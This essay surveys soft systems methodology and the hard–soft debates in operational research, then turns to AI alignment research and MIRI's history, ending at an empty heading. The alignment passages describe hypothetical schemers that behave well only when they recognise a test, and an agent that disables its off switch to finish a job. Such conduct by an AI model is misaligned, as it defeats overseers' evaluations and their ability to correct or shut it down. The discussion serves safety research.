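*Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) describes soft systems methodology (SSM) as a process in which people "learn their way" from finding out about a situation to doing something about it. Checkland set out seven stages in his 1981 book, but later preferred four activities (finding out, modelling, debating and acting) because the seven stages looked too much like a recipe. People move back and forth between these activities and keep finding out about the situation throughout.

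Analysts usually begin with a rich picture, a hand-drawn sketch of the people in a situation, their relationships and their worries. For the factory, it might show the owner watching the profits, workers coughing, neighbours writing to the council, and the production office redoing its plan every week. The analyst shows the sketch to these people and asks what is wrong with it. Checkland favours drawings because prose describes relationships one at a time.

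Three sets of questions go with the picture. Analysis One covers who asked for the study, who is carrying it out, and who could plausibly own the problem. The analyst can name owners who don't yet know they have a problem. When the Lancaster group helped a community centre in a run-down part of Liverpool, it considered the city's social services department as a possible owner, though nobody there had yet thought of the centre as an issue. Analysis Two covers roles, norms and values. Analysis Three covers power, meaning what people in this particular organisation need to get their way, such as rank, knowledge, charm or long service.

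The next step is to write root definitions, each of which describes a purposeful activity from one declared point of view, often in the form "do P by Q in order to achieve R". The factory's owner might recognise "a system to fill orders by scheduling machines and labour, in order to earn a profit". A neighbour might prefer "a system to settle the dispute over fumes by measuring them and negotiating limits, in order to let the factory and the households live side by side".

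The CATWOE checklist helps the analyst to notice what a definition leaves out. Its letters stand for customers, actors, transformation, worldview, owners and environment.

| | Filling orders | Settling the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Customers: who gains or suffers | Buyers, who get the goods; neighbours, who get the fumes | Neighbours, workers and the factory's owner |
| Actors: who does the work | The production office and the workers | The plant manager and a residents' committee |
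| Transformation: what turns into what | Unfilled orders into filled orders | An open dispute into a settled one |
| Worldview: what makes this worth doing | A factory exists to serve its buyers at a profit | A factory needs the consent of the people beside it |
| Owners: who could stop it | The factory's owner | Either side, by walking out |
| Environment: what the actors take as given | 100 machine hours, 80 labour hours, the law | The law and the price of filters |

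The transformation causes the most trouble. The output must be the input in a changed state, but beginners tend to confuse the input with the resources used to change it. Checkland's favourite example of a mistake is turning "need for food" into "food", since a need cannot become food.

From each root definition the analyst builds a conceptual model, a set of usually five to nine activities with arrows showing which depend on which. Checkland thinks this should take about 20 minutes. To settle the dispute, somebody would have to find out how the fumes affect people, measure the fumes, work out what it would cost to reduce them, propose limits, agree on the limits, and keep production within them. Proposing limits depends on the first three activities. The analyst then adds activities for monitoring the others against three criteria and correcting them. Efficacy is whether the dispute gets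 settled at all, efficiency is whether settling it takes no more time and money than necessary, and effectiveness is whether settling it helps the two sides to live together.

This model doesn't describe the actual factory. There may be no residents' committee, and perhaps nobody has ever tried to settle anything. An ordinary OR analyst who models a production line has to check the model against the world, for example by feeding in the last six months' inputs and comparing the calculated output with the actual output. A conceptual model in SSM can't be tested this way, because it isn't a description of what happens. The analyst can only check that its activities follow from the root definition. Checkland insists that the models are devices to "stimulate, feed and structure" a debate, so there should always be several. For the same reason, he likes to draw them by hand with wobbly outlines,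 because straight lines and boxes look too much like facts.

In the comparison, people go through a model one activity at a time and ask whether anyone does it now, and if so who, how, and how well. At the factory they might discover that nobody has measured the fumes, which would mean the harm of 10 per unit in the earlier calculation was a guess. They would have had no reason to ask about this if they had used only the order-filling model.

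The debate then turns to possible changes. A change must be both desirable in the light of the models and culturally feasible, meaning that these particular people, with their history and habits, could live with it. A residents' veto over each week's production plan would fit the second root definition, but the owner would never agree. Monthly meetings with published fume readings might meet both conditions. Checkland calls such an outcome an accommodation. The owner and the neighbours still disagree about what the factory is for, but they agree on something to do next. Doing it changes the situation, and the inquiry can begin again.

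### Two studies in the health service

In 1997 the Salford and Trafford Health Authority, in Greater Manchester, wanted more integrated services for children. Salford Community Trust, one of the organisations involved, set up a project to produce a "service specification". Mingers lists what went wrong. Nobody had agreed what a service specification was or which services it should cover. The several agencies that worked with children disagreed about the future of the services and how to run the project. Local and national politics were also involved.

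In *Process and content*, Checkland and Winter (2006) used SSM to design a process for producing a specification, rather than to work on the services directly. NHS staff would then carry out that process. Checkland and Winter also came to think that the analyst belongs on the list of possible problem owners, because the analyst has the problem of how to conduct the study. An agreed process is a modest product, but it was a sensible one for agencies that could not agree how to start.

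Checkland gives more detail about the models used in an earlier NHS study. The government had recently divided the service into purchasers, such as health authorities, which bought care for the local population, and providers, such as hospitals, which supplied it under contract. The Lancaster researchers first built a model of contracting based on their own interests in topics such as information and organisational change, without observing the NHS. They then used it to structure open-ended interviews with more than 60 health service professionals.

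The researchers went through a daunting amount of interview material and picked out the nouns and verbs that people had used about contracting and what they expected from it. They built a second model from these words, working backwards, without a root definition. They treated the difference between the two models as a record of what they had learned.

Ten pieces of action research followed. In one strand, the researchers spent two years following one health authority and one acute hospital. They drew a rich picture, known as "the briar patch" because it was so tangled, then talked people through it in a second round of interviews and asked them to correct it. They wanted their final model to be a set of activities that could have generated everything they had seen, and they went back over 47 earlier models of purchasing and providing to find suitable language for it.

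This last model is hard to assess because the researchers built it afterwards to fit all their observations, so its fit is no evidence that it is right. They could have tested it by predicting what the next authority and hospital would do, but Checkland thinks that would misunderstand its purpose. The researchers used it as a frame for their other projects. Checkland calls this use of SSM sense-making and says it became much more common during the 1990s, especially in the public sector.

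He contrasts it with studies that led directly to action. At a firm he calls Index Publishing and Printing, the publishers and the printers had very different cultures and got on badly. The firm set up a new process for deciding where to print, and a new unit to run it. An outsider could go back a year later and look for this sort of change.

### Cognitive mapping and strategic choice

Colin Eden and his colleagues developed cognitive mapping because people in a difficult situation often understand it differently without realising it. The analyst interviews each person separately and draws that person's beliefs as short phrases joined by arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects. Each phrase has two poles, an idea from the psychologist George Kelly, who thought that people understand things through contrasts. The factory's owner might link "make y rather than drop it" to "healthy profits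 rather than thin ones". A worker might link the same phrase to "people off sick rather than at work", and from there to thin profits. The combined map contains a chain of causes that the owner had missed. Eden's group later made mapping the first step of a longer process, in which managers negotiate a strategy in workshops with the combined map on a screen.

John Friend and others developed the strategic choice approach from the 1960s at the Institute for Operational Research, which the OR Society ran jointly with the Tavistock Institute, a social science centre. Their early clients were local councils and town planners, who had to make several connected decisions without knowing enough about any of them. In the shaping mode, a group decides which decisions to consider together. At the factory, these might be whether to keep making y, what to do about the fumes (filters, masks or nothing),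 and whether to compensate the neighbours. In the designing mode, the group looks for pairs of options that don't go together. The three decisions allow twelve combinations. If dropping y rules out filters, masks and compensation, and keeping y rules out doing nothing about the fumes, five remain. In the comparing mode, the group compares these schemes in pairs, on criteria that need not be in money, and rates the advantages from "negligible" to "extreme". In the choosing mode, the group agrees what to do now and what to leave until it knows more. It might hand out masks now, ask for a quote for filters, and postpone the decision on compensation until someone has measured the fumes.

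### Who gets a say

Michael Jackson, a systems researcher at Hull, argued from the early 1980s that methods such as SSM leave the powerful in charge. These methods depend on open debate, but people seldom debate as equals with those who can sack them. A nurse who attends a workshop with the manager who sets her shifts will choose her words carefully. Any accommodation they reach is likely to suit the manager, yet it will look as though everybody agreed.

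Checkland replies that critics who call SSM "managerialist", "radical" or "conservative" have confused a methodology, which is a set of principles, with a method, which is how a particular person applies those principles in a particular situation. In his view, these labels could describe a particular use of SSM but not the methodology itself.

By this reasoning, nobody can credit SSM with a workshop in which the porters spoke up, any more than they can blame it for one that the managers dominated. The principles also favor the powerful a little, because one of them is cultural feasibility, and the people with the most power have the most say over what is feasible. The residents' veto failed because it was not considered culturally feasible. The choice of client matters too. In the first Lancaster study, at a failing textile company, nobody on the shop floor could have hired the researchers,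 who came in through a new marketing director. The other managers were suspicious of the director, and the researchers had to take this into account when trying to influence the company.

SSM does give analysts some ways to notice power, including Analysis Three and the freedom to name absent problem owners. Checkland admits that Analysis Three calls for tact, because people in many organisations lack the confidence to discuss power openly. Jackson could fairly answer that these are the organisations that need it most. Critics in his tradition proposed stronger remedies. Werner Ulrich's critical systems heuristics, for example, is a set of questions for challenging whoever decided what a plan should take into account and leave out. But somebody still has to get the owner to answer the questions, and changing the method cannot by itself give the neighbours a seat on the board.

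### Was it new?

In an article also called *Soft Systems Methodology*, Reisman and Oral (2005) complain that soft systems people took credit for what good OR workers had always done. They quote the 1957 textbook that Ackoff wrote with Churchman and a colleague, which tells analysts to identify everyone a decision affects and find out what they want. They also cite a project for the Jewish Community Federation of Cleveland, in which the federation's staff joined the research team and a committee of its leaders oversaw the work. Reisman had written in 1979 that a client's first statement of what is needed often changes considerably as the analyst comes to understand the situation.

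They have a good case about practice. Tomlinson's figures from the Coal Board also suggest that capable OR groups spent much of their time helping managers understand their situation. Their case about ideas is weaker, because the 1957 textbook treats the interests of other people as a source of "limitations on possible solutions". The analyst therefore consults the neighbours and adds a constraint to the owner's problem. In SSM the neighbours get their own root definition, with a different purpose and measure of success. An analyst could follow the textbook without ever building the second column of the table above.

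Pidd considers a related charge, that soft methods only codify what intelligent practitioners do anyway, and replies that "things are not that simple". Even if the charge were true, codifying would be useful for teaching. A university can teach students to write two root definitions before they look at the data, though it can't teach them to be as shrewd as a wartime scientist.

Reisman and Oral also dispute that hard and soft thinking exclude each other. They see SSM as most useful for finding the right problem and hard methods as most useful for solving it. Checkland's account is compatible with this view, since he treats the pursuit of a clear objective as one kind of purposeful action, though an uncommon one in management. Reisman and Oral concede that university OR had drifted so far from practice that it "created the need for some reaction". That explanation fits the general mood of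 the 1970s but not Checkland's account of how SSM began. He and the other early researchers were former managers, and they were reacting to the failure of systems engineering in their clients' offices.

### Can anyone test it?

In 1998 a referee for the journal *Operations Research* told Mingers that soft methods only mask "the preconceived notions and prejudices of the investigator". Mingers answered that the methods do work with preconceptions, but that these belong to the people in the situation, and the facilitator brings them out and sets them against one another.

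This is only a partial answer, because the facilitator also chooses which models to build. Checkland says that any human situation allows a huge number of models, and a study uses only a handful. Two facilitators at the factory could easily choose different ones and end up with different changes. Two analysts could differ just as much over what to put in the objective of a linear programme, even though they would both get 1,800 if they solved the same one. Readers of the finished programme might never learn that there was a choice, whereas in SSM the facilitator at least has to declare the worldview behind each model.

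Checkland himself concluded in 1972, in the first published account of the method, that nobody can decide whether a methodology works. If a user says that it works, an improvised approach might still have done better, and if a user says that it fails, the user might have been incompetent.

That is right for any single study, but much less convincing for a hundred. Surgical results depend on the surgeon, and patients differ, yet medical researchers can compare operations by randomly assigning many patients to them. A health ministry that had to reorganise forty districts could offer SSM to twenty, chosen at random, and let the others proceed as they liked. Deciding what to measure would be the hard part, since the people in a wicked problem disagree about what success is. The ministry could ask managers, staff and patients beforehand what they hoped for, then report the results separately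 for each group.

The existing evidence falls far short of this. Mingers relies partly on a 1992 survey he ran with a colleague. More than 90 SSM users replied, and 63 per cent of them rated their success with it as good or very good. The response rate was 47 per cent. If SSM users replied at that rate, between 30 and 83 per cent of all those approached would have given such a rating, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The respondents were also judging their own work. Mingers's claim that his evidence shows "conclusively" that soft OR succeeds in practice goes well beyond that evidence.

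In *An analysis of the role of soft systems methodology*, Dickinson tried SSM in two English health authorities to study its effectiveness and the facilitator's role. Herefordshire used it to design a care pathway for stroke patients, and Sandwell used it for work on information management. Because the tasks were so different, a better result in one place could be due to the task as easily as to the facilitator. For *Understanding the Contribution and Challenges of Using Soft Systems Methodology* (2017), researchers interviewed senior people from 16 public agencies four months after using SSM to encourage them to work in partnership. The delay is useful because almost any workshop seems successful right after it ends.

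Mingers proposes a research programme that would compare projects using soft methods, hard methods, both, or neither. He warns that it would be difficult to measure success and to tell how much of it was due to the method. Including projects with no method would matter most, because people who spend several days discussing a shared problem may well make progress without writing any root definitions.

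## Did the two sides of operational research reconcile?

The two sides of OR coexist, largely in different countries and journals, but have not merged. Dwivedi and Midgley, in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, describe a "paradigm war" in the late 1970s and early 1980s that threatened to split the field into two camps with hardly any common ground. They believe the field has since moved beyond it. Several people did work out how hard and soft methods could coexist, and many British analysts now use both. But few projects combine them, and the leading American journals have published almost nothing on soft OR.

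### Matching the method to the situation

Michael Jackson, who had criticised SSM for leaving the powerful in charge, also made the best-known proposal for reconciling the two sides. In 1984 he and Paul Keys argued that hard methods are more useful when the people involved agree about the situation and the purpose of the work, and soft methods when they disagree. They sorted situations into a four-box grid by whether people agreed and whether the system was simple or complex. In 1987 Jackson added situations in which some people can force others to comply, and by 2019 the grid had nine boxes.

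In airline crew pairing, the managers at least agree on the goal, which is to cover the flights cheaply. The dispute over the factory's fumes counts as a disagreement, or as a coercive situation if the owner can simply ignore the neighbours.

In 1988 Jackson added that, before choosing a method, analysts should discuss the client's request with the other people concerned and consider who has power over whom. This grew into critical systems thinking, in which analysts draw on many systems methods and consider what each one is good for and whose interests it serves. Three books launched the approach in 1991. Dwivedi and Midgley report that one of the books sold over 20,000 copies, and that a group of about 20 researchers grew to more than a hundred authors within five years.

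Matching a method to a situation is difficult because somebody has to classify the situation first. The factory's owner might sincerely tell the analyst that everybody agrees, and the analyst would learn otherwise only by talking to the neighbours. Jackson's 1988 advice helps with this, but many situations also fit several categories at once.

*Soft OR Comes of Age* (Mingers, 2011) describes the Cooum, a slow river full of raw sewage in the Indian city of Chennai. Engineers can model how tides, sand bars and the monsoon affect the water. But several public bodies share responsibility for the river and dispute who is in charge of what, while poverty and a growing population add to the sewage. Earlier engineering projects worked in one place for a while and then failed. A purely hard study might well fail in the same way, but some modelling is needed to predict where the sludge will go, which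 a purely soft study could not do.

### Combining methods in one project

Mingers prefers to use both kinds of method on the same situation, an approach he calls multimethodology. He argues that every complex situation has some aspects that suit quantitative analysis and others, such as culture and power, that don't. The geographer Martin Bunch worked this way on the Cooum River. He used SSM in workshops with local people and officials, and linked the conceptual models to a computer simulation of the river.

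At the factory, a cognitive map could show the owner that the fumes from y keep workers at home, and measurements could turn that link into the tighter labour constraint that cut the best plan to 30 units of x and 40 of y. The hard model would then help the next meeting by showing that, even with the new constraint, the factory should drop y only if the harm to the neighbours is more than 5 per unit. The two sides would only need to agree on whether the harm is above 5, not on an exact price for the fumes.

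Richard Ormerod's work for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, which he described in *Interfaces* in 1996, is among the best-known projects to combine methods. The company needed a new strategy for its information systems. Ormerod used cognitive mapping to bring out managers' ideas about the business, SSM to model the activities the systems would have to support, and strategic choice to help managers decide between options. All three methods are soft, so the project shows that soft methods combine well with one another but provides much less evidence about combining them with hard ones.

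Ormerod's own account of what OR people do depends less on named methods. He divided an analyst's skills into "smart bits", "helpful ways" and "things that matter" (Ranyard, Fildes and Hu, 2014, *Reassessing the Scope of OR Practice*). The smart bits are the mathematical models and algorithms. The helpful ways are the skills of working with clients, such as running a meeting of people who disagree. Knowing what matters means understanding the organisation well enough to decide what the study should include.

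In this account, even a wholly mathematical project needs helpful ways of working with people. An airline's pricing algorithm is no use if the sales staff keep overruling it, and somebody has to find out why. The analyst may do this without drawing a rich picture. Tomlinson's colleagues at the Coal Board worked in much this way, and one of them, Hylton Boothroyd, called it "articulate intervention".

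Jackson offers a grid for choosing a method, Mingers recommends using several, and Ormerod describes what a good analyst does whatever the method. Ormerod's scheme is the easiest to accept, because hardly anyone would deny that analysts should work in helpful ways. But it does less to distinguish OR from other professions. Few others offered managers mathematical modelling in the 1950s, but many consultants can run a meeting. Ormerod predicted in 1997 that large consultancies and small specialist firms would take over this kind of work, and that it would remain separate from OR.

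### Can the philosophies be combined?

Some critics thought that combining hard and soft methods made no sense. The sociologists Gibson Burrell and Gareth Morgan had argued in 1979 that the main schools of social theory rest on contradictory assumptions, so nobody can work within two of them at once. On this view, an OR analyst who checks one model against the facts and uses another only to start a debate seems to hold contradictory beliefs about whether the situation has a correct description.

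Mingers replies that someone must decide what the problem is before building a mathematical model. This means choosing a timescale, objectives and a boundary for the problem, and none of these choices is objective. He concludes that OR is "intrinsically Soft". He also points out that analysts can apply hard techniques in soft ways, for example by using a simulation to explore what particular managers believe.

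The first part of this reply proves less than Mingers wants. The factory's owner chooses whether the fumes count, but a unit of x takes two hours on the machine whatever anyone thinks. The reply does show that one study can contain both kinds of statement. An analyst can check the machine hours with a stopwatch and treat the charge for harm as a matter for debate without contradiction.

The philosophies do clash when someone's point of view includes a factual mistake. Suppose the owner sincerely believes the fumes are harmless. A facilitator who records this as one worldview among several is unfair to the workers, but an analyst who corrects it in front of everyone may lose the owner's cooperation. Neither school of OR offers a rule for this, so the analyst has to decide case by case which beliefs to test and which to respect.

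In practice, habit may be a bigger obstacle than philosophy. In 2002 Mingers and a colleague surveyed practitioners who combined methods, and 64 of them described 167 projects. Their median rating of their own success was 6 out of 7, but most of the combinations used only hard methods or only soft ones. Mingers suggests that people's psychology and culture tend to make them comfortable in one camp or the other.

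### Who uses soft methods?

The best evidence on the use of problem structuring methods comes from a survey that the International Federation of Operational Research Societies (IFORS) ran in 2008 and 2009. It produced 254 usable responses from people in 180 organisations. Ranyard and colleagues report how many respondents had used each method at least occasionally, which could mean once a year.

| Method | United Kingdom (81 people) | Elsewhere (164 people) |
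|---|---|---|
| Cognitive mapping | 48% | 23% |
| Soft systems methodology | 37% | 16% |
| Strategic choice | 25% | 11% |
| Any problem structuring method | 62% | 27% |

These figures probably make soft methods look more popular than they were. The respondents came from national OR societies, so the survey missed most of the people who do similar work under other job titles. About a sixth were academics who also did consultancy. The row for cognitive mapping includes influence diagrams, which many analysts use as a step towards building a mathematical model. Still, the gap between Britain and the rest of the world is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

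Frances O'Brien reached a gloomier conclusion in 2011, after surveying practitioners, mostly in Britain, about the tools they used to support strategy. Many used general management tools such as SWOT analysis, a list of an organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Far fewer used SSM or Eden's methods, although more had heard of them than 15 years earlier. She later interviewed four experienced practitioners, who supported strategy with statistics, spreadsheets and simulation but had little direct part in forming it.

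The two sets of results are compatible because IFORS asked whether people had used a method for any purpose, while O'Brien asked about strategy, where soft OR people had made their largest claims. In the IFORS survey, 93 per cent of those who used problem structuring methods also did some strategic planning, but so did 60 per cent of those who didn't use them.

Ranyard and colleagues also sorted the respondents by the sets of tools they used. Of those who used the traditional mathematical set, 54 per cent also used at least one other. However, relatively few of the strategic planning applications mixed problem structuring methods with traditional OR. The overlap may not amount to reconciliation, because many analysts seem to use both kinds of tool but seldom on the same project.

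### Why the American journals stayed closed

Ranyard and colleagues searched journals from 2010 to 2014 for the phrases "soft OR", "soft methods", "problem structuring" and "strategy tools". They found none in over 1,000 articles in the leading American journals. In three journals that they counted as non-American (the *European Journal of Operational Research*, the *Journal of the Operational Research Society* and *Omega*), 58 of the 4,296 articles matched. At that rate, a thousand American articles would have included about 13 matches, so chance can't explain the zero. A search for a few phrases will miss some papers, but even if it missed half, soft OR would still make up less than 3 per cent of the non-American total.

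In *Soft OR Comes of Age*, Mingers explains this as a set of vicious circles. *Operations Research* does not publish soft papers, so nobody submits them. American academics therefore seldom read any, and assume that soft OR is not proper OR. Young researchers avoid the subject if they need publications in top journals to get a permanent post, so the editors have little American work to consider.

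The journal's stated policy supports him. David Simchi-Levi, who became its editor in 2006, promised to broaden its content, but the 16 areas he listed did not include soft OR, and he asked for papers "based on rigorous mathematical models". When 49 academics complained in a public letter in 2009, he repeated the condition.

Vicious circles help explain why an exclusion persists, but they are less useful for explaining how it began. Between 1955 and 1971, the two leading American OR journals published about fifteen papers by Ackoff and Churchman that Mingers would now class as soft OR. Americans in general were not hostile to such work either. Researchers in public policy and information systems used cognitive mapping and SSM, and published the results in prestigious journals in their own fields. The leading American information systems journal had also once accepted only quantitative research,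 until its editors decided to look for good qualitative papers and appointed people who could judge them. OR's editors could probably have done the same.

Some people also sincerely believed that soft OR was not really OR. Dyson, O'Brien and Shah recall in *Soft OR and Practice* that the American Robert Machol asserted that a 1980 case study by Eden and a colleague was not OR. In reply, they went through the profiles of 43 founders of OR and found that ten, including Ackoff, Herbert Simon and John von Neumann, had directly influenced the inventors of soft methods. Ancestry is a weak argument for a method's value, since a founder's ideas can lead to bad methods, but it is a better reply to the charge that soft OR came from outside the subject.

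*Soft OR and Practice* appeared in *Operations Research* in 2021. This was a real change for the journal, though the paper argues for soft OR and does not report a soft study. Dyson and colleagues count a project as soft OR if a group draws an influence diagram and uses it to reach a decision. If the group then turns the diagram into a numerical simulation, the project as a whole no longer counts. This definition excludes mixed projects from the soft literature, so a merger would be hard to see in the statistics.

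### Prizes, practitioners and analytics

The professional societies tried to bring theory and practice together by giving prizes. The best known is the Edelman award from INFORMS, and EURO, the European association of OR societies, and Britain's OR Society give similar ones. *Interfaces* publishes papers by the Edelman finalists. Ranyard and colleagues cite studies of these entries as evidence that mathematical OR had brought companies strategic advantages, in revenue management for example. These studies count against Ackoff's view that such work was only tactical. But organizations don't enter failed projects, so the entries can't show how often OR succeeds.

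The prizes probably did less for soft OR. It is easier to tell judges how much an algorithm saved than how much a company gained because two departments started talking to each other. *Interfaces* did publish some soft papers, and Mingers found no other American OR journal that did. But *Soft OR and Practice* cites preliminary research by one of its authors suggesting that even contributors to *Interfaces* say little about how they worked out what the problem was. Many of them may have had useful methods for doing this and left them out of their papers.

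Meanwhile, people outside operational research were taking up similar work. Business analytics is the use of large collections of data, with statistics and computing, to guide business decisions. It became fashionable after a 2006 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Ranyard and colleagues found 24 references to analytics and 3 to operations research in that magazine between then and 2014.

Hard OR people had claimed the numerical analysis of a company's operations as their field, and soft OR people had claimed the strategic questions that interest senior managers. Analytics specialists offered something to the audiences of both. They used data that companies already had to predict which borrowers would default and which customers would respond to an advertisement, and executives came to see this as a source of strategic advantage. Analytics specialists also had a stronger position in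 the organisation, because companies often made analytics part of how they ran marketing or credit, whereas OR groups mostly worked as consultants, who don't own the process or its data.

OR and analytics use overlapping skills but emphasise different ones. When INFORMS members who knew both fields rated nine quantitative skills, they put optimisation first for OR and last for analytics. They put statistics first for analytics and sixth for OR. Most of these members were probably OR analysts, so the ratings may reflect how OR sees analytics as much as the work itself.

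OR societies responded quickly. INFORMS created a qualification for analytics professionals and added "Business Analytics" to the name of its practitioners' conference, where attendance almost doubled. The Irish OR society renamed itself the Analytics Society of Ireland, and *Interfaces* later became the *INFORMS Journal on Applied Analytics*. The research journals were slower. Ranyard and colleagues counted no analytics-oriented papers in *Operations Research* between 2006 and 2014. They also remark that some definitions of analytics seem to include all of OR except problem structuring methods. On those definitions, hard OR was merging with statistics and computing while soft OR stayed outside.

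### Soft OR at fifty

For EURO's fiftieth anniversary, the editors of the *European Journal of Operational Research* invited reviews of the field's main branches. EURO (2025) lists 25 reviews, on subjects such as vehicle routing, inventory and scheduling. One of them, *Fifty years of Soft Operational Research* (White, 2026), covers what EURO and the journal contributed to soft OR's foundation and development. Soft OR therefore has an official place beside the mathematical branches in Europe. The large reference article by Petropoulos and colleagues also has authors from both sides, including White.

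Some soft ideas have moved into neighbouring branches. *Fifty years of decision analysis in operational research* (Borgonovo, 2026), another of the anniversary reviews, begins its account of methods with value-focused thinking, which it treats as a problem structuring method. In this approach, devised by Ralph Keeney, people work out what they care about before they look at the options. Mingers had thought it could count as soft OR, although its users eventually try to quantify everything. This is probably the closest the two sides have come to merging, and it happened within decision analysis, where analysts had always needed to ask people what they wanted.

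An official place has not led to many papers. Between 2022 and 2024 the journal received 23 submissions with the keyword "problem structuring" and accepted 6. For supply chain management it received 1,161 and accepted 85. The numbers for problem structuring are small, and authors of soft papers may have chosen other keywords, such as "group decisions and negotiations". But hostile editors probably don't explain the shortage of submissions, because the journal accepted 26% of the problem structuring papers and only 7% of the supply chain papers, and one of its editors, Mike Yearworth, works on problem structuring himself. There may be more activity outside the journals. *The application of problem structuring methods as a response to problem complexity* (2025) reports that the use of these methods has increased and that multimethodology remains popular.

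The two sides are also taking up generative AI separately. *The use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in operations research* (Zhou and Sheu, 2025) reviews its use in OR under keywords such as optimisation, simulation and mathematical programming. White chaired a separate soft OR session, *Impact of AI on Soft OR*, at EURO's 2025 conference in Leeds.

Much of the soft work aims to save labour, since a facilitator can spend weeks turning interviews and documents into a map. Yearworth (2025), in *Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform*, proposes using software to sort very large numbers of documents by topic, as a basis for first drafts of causal maps, and asking language models for general knowledge about the problem. CECAN (2025), a British centre for policy evaluation, has published guidance for analysts on using language models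 in this kind of mapping. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026), in *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, tested AI assistants on what people contributed to organised discussions. A third of the participants remained sceptical, though they accepted that organisers could use AI to help revise contributions.

*The future of SSM given generative AI*, a paper accepted in December 2025, goes further. Its author asked the chatbot Grok 3 to write root definitions for different parties to the war in Ukraine, then chose one and developed it with the chatbot into a conceptual model. The author concluded that people no longer need to know how to build such models, only how to use them in an inquiry.

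If that is right, it removes one obstacle to soft OR, the difficulty of training people to do it. But Checkland thought that a conceptual model should take about 20 minutes to build. Most of the effort goes into getting people who disagree into a room and keeping them there until they find something they can all live with. None of the parties to the war took part in the exercise with Grok, so none of them could object to the purposes it attributed to them, and none agreed to do anything.

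## What do the formal and the sociotechnical camps in alignment research believe?

The formal camp believes that tests cannot show whether a very capable AI system is safe, so researchers need exact concepts, and if possible proofs, that also cover untested situations. The sociotechnical camp believes that safety depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and under whose rules, so nobody can establish it by studying the model alone. Most alignment work inside AI companies belongs to neither camp, and both camps criticize it.

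### The trouble with passing a test

Suppose a company has built a system that is either well behaved or a schemer, which behaves well only when it recognises a test. The company starts with even odds and runs 100 tests, and the system passes them all. If a schemer would recognise 90 per cent of tests, it would almost certainly have failed at least one, so the odds are now about 38,000 to 1 that the system is well behaved. If a schemer would recognise 99 per cent, the odds are only 2.7 to 1. At 99.9 per cent they are 1.1 to 1, so the company has learned almost nothing.

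The company could run more tests. A thousand passes would bring the odds against the 99 per cent schemer to about 23,000 to 1 if its slips were independent. They probably aren't, because a system that notices one artificial-looking inbox will tend to notice the others. A schemer might also wait for an opportunity that no tester can safely offer, such as control of a real power station.

A proof would avoid this weakness, because it covers every case within its assumptions, including cases where the system detects that it is not being observed. The case for proofs therefore gets stronger as systems get better at detecting tests. But Großmann points to results showing that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given alignment property. These are worst-case results, so it may still be possible to prove useful things about restricted systems.

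How much to worry about the schemer depends on how likely training is to produce one. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described two possible worlds in an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, while in "Basinland" it is a search for training conditions that lead to good behaviour. He said we don't know which world we are in.

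Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods or understanding. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". Getting them to do so would be much easier than giving them exactly the right values. But the inputs that matter most include real chances to seize control, which are the hardest to test.

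### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, did more than anyone else to establish formal alignment work. According to a MIRI strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

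From 2013, MIRI concentrated on what it later called agent foundations. Nobody knew how a superintelligent system would work, so the researchers studied problems that any reasoning agent would face. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes this as developing "the basic conceptual tools and theory" most likely to help engineers later. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on subjects including decision theory, learning human values and the topics discussed below.

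One problem MIRI worked on was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It therefore assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that a particular digit of pi is a 7, even if no computer has calculated that digit. A reasoner without time to calculate it should instead assign a probability of about one in ten. MIRI wanted rules for assigning such probabilities sensibly and revising them as the calculation goes on.

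Another was corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its job and nothing if someone switches it off first. It does best by disabling the switch. If its designers award 12 for being switched off, it does best by pressing the switch itself. If they award exactly 10, it is indifferent between finishing and being switched off, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. These obvious changes to the score don't give the agent a reason to keep people in charge.

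A third problem, Vingean reflection, concerns agents that must reason about something smarter than themselves. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win but can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. An AI system that designs its successor would need similar confidence about a machine whose individual decisions it can't predict.

None of this required a trained model, and in 2014 there was no model worth asking about such things.

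### MIRI changes course

Machine learning was advancing quickly, and in July 2016 MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the institute would spend about half its time on a second agenda, on aligning advanced learning systems. In 2017 MIRI started another programme that involved much more engineering. It also decided to keep its research private by default, according to its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Nate Soares, who ran the institute, presented the new programme as a way of using software and experiments to attack the same confusions.

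By December 2020 Soares thought this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, with the aim of getting governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The following June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving to work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

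MIRI still saw a need for theory but no longer believed the work could be done in time. Its leaders thought humanity understood far too little about aligning smarter-than-human systems, and said MIRI had made little progress relative to what was required. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing in a note to the strategy update that research remained MIRI's advantage over other groups and that its theorists could help regulators write safety standards.

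This history is weak evidence that agent foundations was the wrong subject, because a small team may not have had enough time. It is better evidence that the work was too slow, since the programme's founders, who had the most reason to believe in it, stopped expecting it to finish before advanced AI arrived. They turned instead to a treaty, which is the kind of institutional remedy sociotechnical researchers favour, though the founders reached it by a different route.

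### Proofs or clearer ideas?

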